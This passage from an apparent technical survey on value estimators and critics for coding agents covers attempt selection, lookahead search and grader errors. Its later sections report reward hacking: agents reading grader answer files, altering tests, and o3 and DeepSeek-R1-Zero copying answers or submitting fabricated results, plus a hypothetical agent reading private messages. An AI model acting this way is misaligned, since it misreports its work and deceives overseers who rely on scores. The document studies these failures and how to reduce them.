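The researchers tested it on eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four from each of two Claude models. The table covers the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

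| What the critic learned from | AUC | Success when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Whether the code was merged | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Code survival | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and behavioural features | 0.62 | 73.8% |

A critic's AUC barely predicts how well it chooses between attempts at the same task. AUC also compares attempts at different tasks, so a critic can have a good AUC by scoring attempts at easy tasks higher, even if it misjudges attempts at the same task. This seems to have happened with the critic trained only on benchmark attempts, whose AUC was above chance even though its choices were 12 points worse than random ones.

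The gain of 15.9 points over random choice applies only to the mixed tasks. On the other 352, all eight attempts had the same result, so choosing among them made no difference. Across all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that runs attempts one after another and accepts the first one that scores above 0.5. The rule raised success by 17.7 points over random choice and used an average of 1.35 attempts per task instead of eight. Some of this gain may not come from accurate scores, because the critic trained only on benchmark attempts gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though its choices among eight attempts were worse than random.

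### Searching one action at a time

Choosing among finished attempts requires running every attempt to the end. A search can use the estimator earlier, but coding agents usually work in containers whose state developers can't reliably save and restore. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, 2025) works around this with a method called one-step lookahead. At each turn, the agent proposes four actions, an estimator of the action value $Q$ scores them before any of them runs, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one.

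The estimator was trained on 80,000 attempts by successive versions of the agent. Because values depend on the policy, the estimator's prompt identifies the version that made each attempt. The table gives success rates on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Agent based on Qwen | Agent based on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Choosing among five finished attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
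| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The Qwen-based agent solved 40.8% of the full benchmark with eight actions per turn and 15 attempts per task. The gain for GPT-4o is notable because the estimator was not trained on any of GPT-4o's attempts.

Zainullina and colleagues also compared settings of $\lambda$ for the estimator's labels. One-step lookahead worked best with $\lambda = 0.7$, ahead of both pure Monte Carlo labels ($\lambda = 1$) and one-step bootstrapped labels ($\lambda = 0$). They attribute this to the noise in Monte Carlo labels. The PPO studies on maths favoured $\lambda = 1$ for the estimator, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Zainullina and colleagues' estimator learned from a large fixed collection of attempts and had to rank actions, while an estimator in PPO has to track a changing policy.

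Search also worked better as the discount approached 1. With a smaller discount, the agent tended to skip useful steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests, because the estimator gave higher values to actions that led to a quick finish.

A search that always takes the highest prediction also tends to select overestimates. Suppose four actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four predictions averages about 0.6. In the Nebius experiments, search raised the predicted values of attempts that went on to fail, and considering more than eight actions brought no further gain. The researchers suggest retraining the estimator on failures found by the search.

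Liu and colleagues prove that if the estimator's errors shift the expected credit for an action by at most $d$, two actions keep their expected order whenever their true chances of success differ by more than $2d$. With $d = 0.05$, the difference has to exceed 0.1, and many choices are closer than that. In Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld test, the estimator correctly ordered only 53% of pairs in the half with the smallest predicted gaps.

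Estimators can also respond to a mistake too late. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's predictions on maths problems fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it. The critic probably couldn't detect the error until its consequences appeared in the text. The paper attributes the delay to the critic's purpose, which is to predict the final result rather than to check each step. That explanation is incomplete, because an error that the model is unlikely to correct lowers the chance of a correct final result as soon as it is made.

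### Predicting the score of unfinished coding attempts

Yao and colleagues tested how early a judge can identify promising coding attempts. Their method, CER, uses a language model instead of a trained value network. CER writes criteria for the task, scores several unfinished attempts against them, and continues those that score highest. It also draws on lessons from other tasks, which another model wrote using those tasks' test results.

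| Success on SWE-bench Verified with up to eight candidates | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| CER after 20 turns | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| CER after 60 turns | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Best earlier type of judge, on finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours CER because the judge of finished attempts did not have the lessons from other tasks. Even so, 20 turns gave enough evidence to beat random choice by four to six points. The researchers observed that agents often correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, which would explain why early evidence is useful.

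The same experiment also tested older trained critics. The 2025 OpenHands critic, applied after 20 to 80 turns, gave 57.8% to 60.4% with Nemotron and 63.4% to 64.6% with Qwen, about the same as random choice. SWE-RM did better with finished attempts, at 61.6% with Nemotron and 67.6% with Qwen. Both critics had learned from other agents' attempts, which may explain part of their weakness.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on early scores alone, stopping every attempt after 40 turns. It solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for training on full attempts and test results, and used 52.7% fewer tokens during reinforcement learning. Yet when two attempts had different test results, the early scores ranked them in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time. Such a noisy reward may have worked because it provided a training signal for more groups of attempts.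 The tests gave every attempt the same result in 34.3% of groups, which provided no training signal, whereas the early judge left only 9.9% of groups unscored.

The evidence for better training is still modest. The error margins don't include differences between training runs, and a stronger model wrote the scoring criteria using test results from earlier attempts. The token count doesn't include that preparation.

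### When acting on a correct prediction does harm

A developer can stop an attempt that seems likely to fail, or try to rescue it. Rescue can disrupt an attempt that would have succeeded, a risk that stopping and starting afresh does not carry. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that reached an AUC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

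On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, one agent's success rate fell from 64.0% to at most 38.5%. Correcting the critic's calibration barely helped. Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which the agent fails without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

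$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld, the estimates were $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain, and the full test found one of 2.8 points. The researchers recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before using such a system, since the critic's accuracy doesn't reveal $r$ or $d$.

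### Errors in the final score

Even a perfect estimator learns only to predict the grader's verdict. Suppose the tests accept a wrong solution with probability $\alpha$ and reject a correct one with probability $\beta$. If $p$ is the chance that the finished solution will be correct, the estimator's target is

$$V = (1-\beta)p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true chances of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.73 and 0.45. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28. An estimator that predicts 0.73 when the true chance is 0.9 would appear perfectly calibrated in any test that uses the same grader.

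This calculation assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to how the agent works. Systematic errors are worse because they can make worse solutions score higher than better ones. For example, a program that just returns the expected outputs for known test inputs may pass every time without solving the task. An estimator that accurately predicts the grader's scores would then give that program a value of 1.

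Coding benchmarks fail some correct solutions and pass some incorrect ones. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. For instance, a test that requires a specific error message rejects correct repairs that word the message differently. An estimator trained on these results would learn to give those repairs a low value.

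A reliable test suite can still measure something other than what users want. Wang and colleagues' critic trained only on benchmark attempts had an AUC of 0.45 for predicting code survival and 0.48 for predicting whether users merged the code, both slightly worse than guessing. Their critic trained on code survival and behavioural features reached 0.69 for survival. But code survival is also an imperfect measure, since users can delete good code when their plans change or keep bad code they haven't noticed.

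### How often agents exploit a grader

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take improper shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The tasks include analysing logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. The benchmark applies rules to the full record of each run to detect shortcuts such as reading the grader's files, altering a test or inventing intermediate results. Across 13 models released up to late 2025, the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Every model's rate rose on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, reaching as much as 22.3%.

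In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a large log. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The run passed because the answers were right, and only the separate check of the model's conduct recorded an exploit. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. The simple checker accepted the results, but recomputation on hidden data showed that they were fabricated.

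A value estimator trained on the passing scores would learn that finding the answer file makes success more likely. If its prediction rose from 0.7 to 1 when the agent opened the file, PPO with $\lambda = 0$ would give that action an advantage of 0.3. A more accurate estimator would credit the exploit more precisely.

Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 shares its architecture and pretraining with R1-Zero but relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning afterwards, and its exploit rate was only 0.6%. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The rates also come from finished models on one set of tasks, so an agent in training could exploit its own grader more or less often.

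### Conduct that the outcome does not reveal

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained. A grader reduces a long episode to one number, so honest work and an improper shortcut can receive the same score. Strong optimization then favours whichever is easier.

If the score depends only on the final state, two actions that lead to the same final states with the same probabilities have equal advantages by definition, whatever else they do. Suppose a shopping agent can check whether a shoe is waterproof by reading the product page or by opening another customer's private messages. If both lead to the right purchase equally often, training does not favour the product page. If the private messages are more informative, training favours reading them.

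This argument applies to graders that look only at the result. A grader that gives its score at the end can still inspect the whole record and give 0 to any episode in which the agent opened private messages. The estimator would then learn to predict a low score as soon as the agent opened them. Such rules cover only the conduct their designers anticipated, and they can also penalize innocent actions. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three doubtful cases, in which the agent had listed a directory without using what it found. Scoring each step with a learned model could cover more kinds of conduct, but agents can exploit step scorers too.

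Developers can also remove opportunities for exploits. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grader's code, varied intermediate outputs and verified each step. These changes reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.
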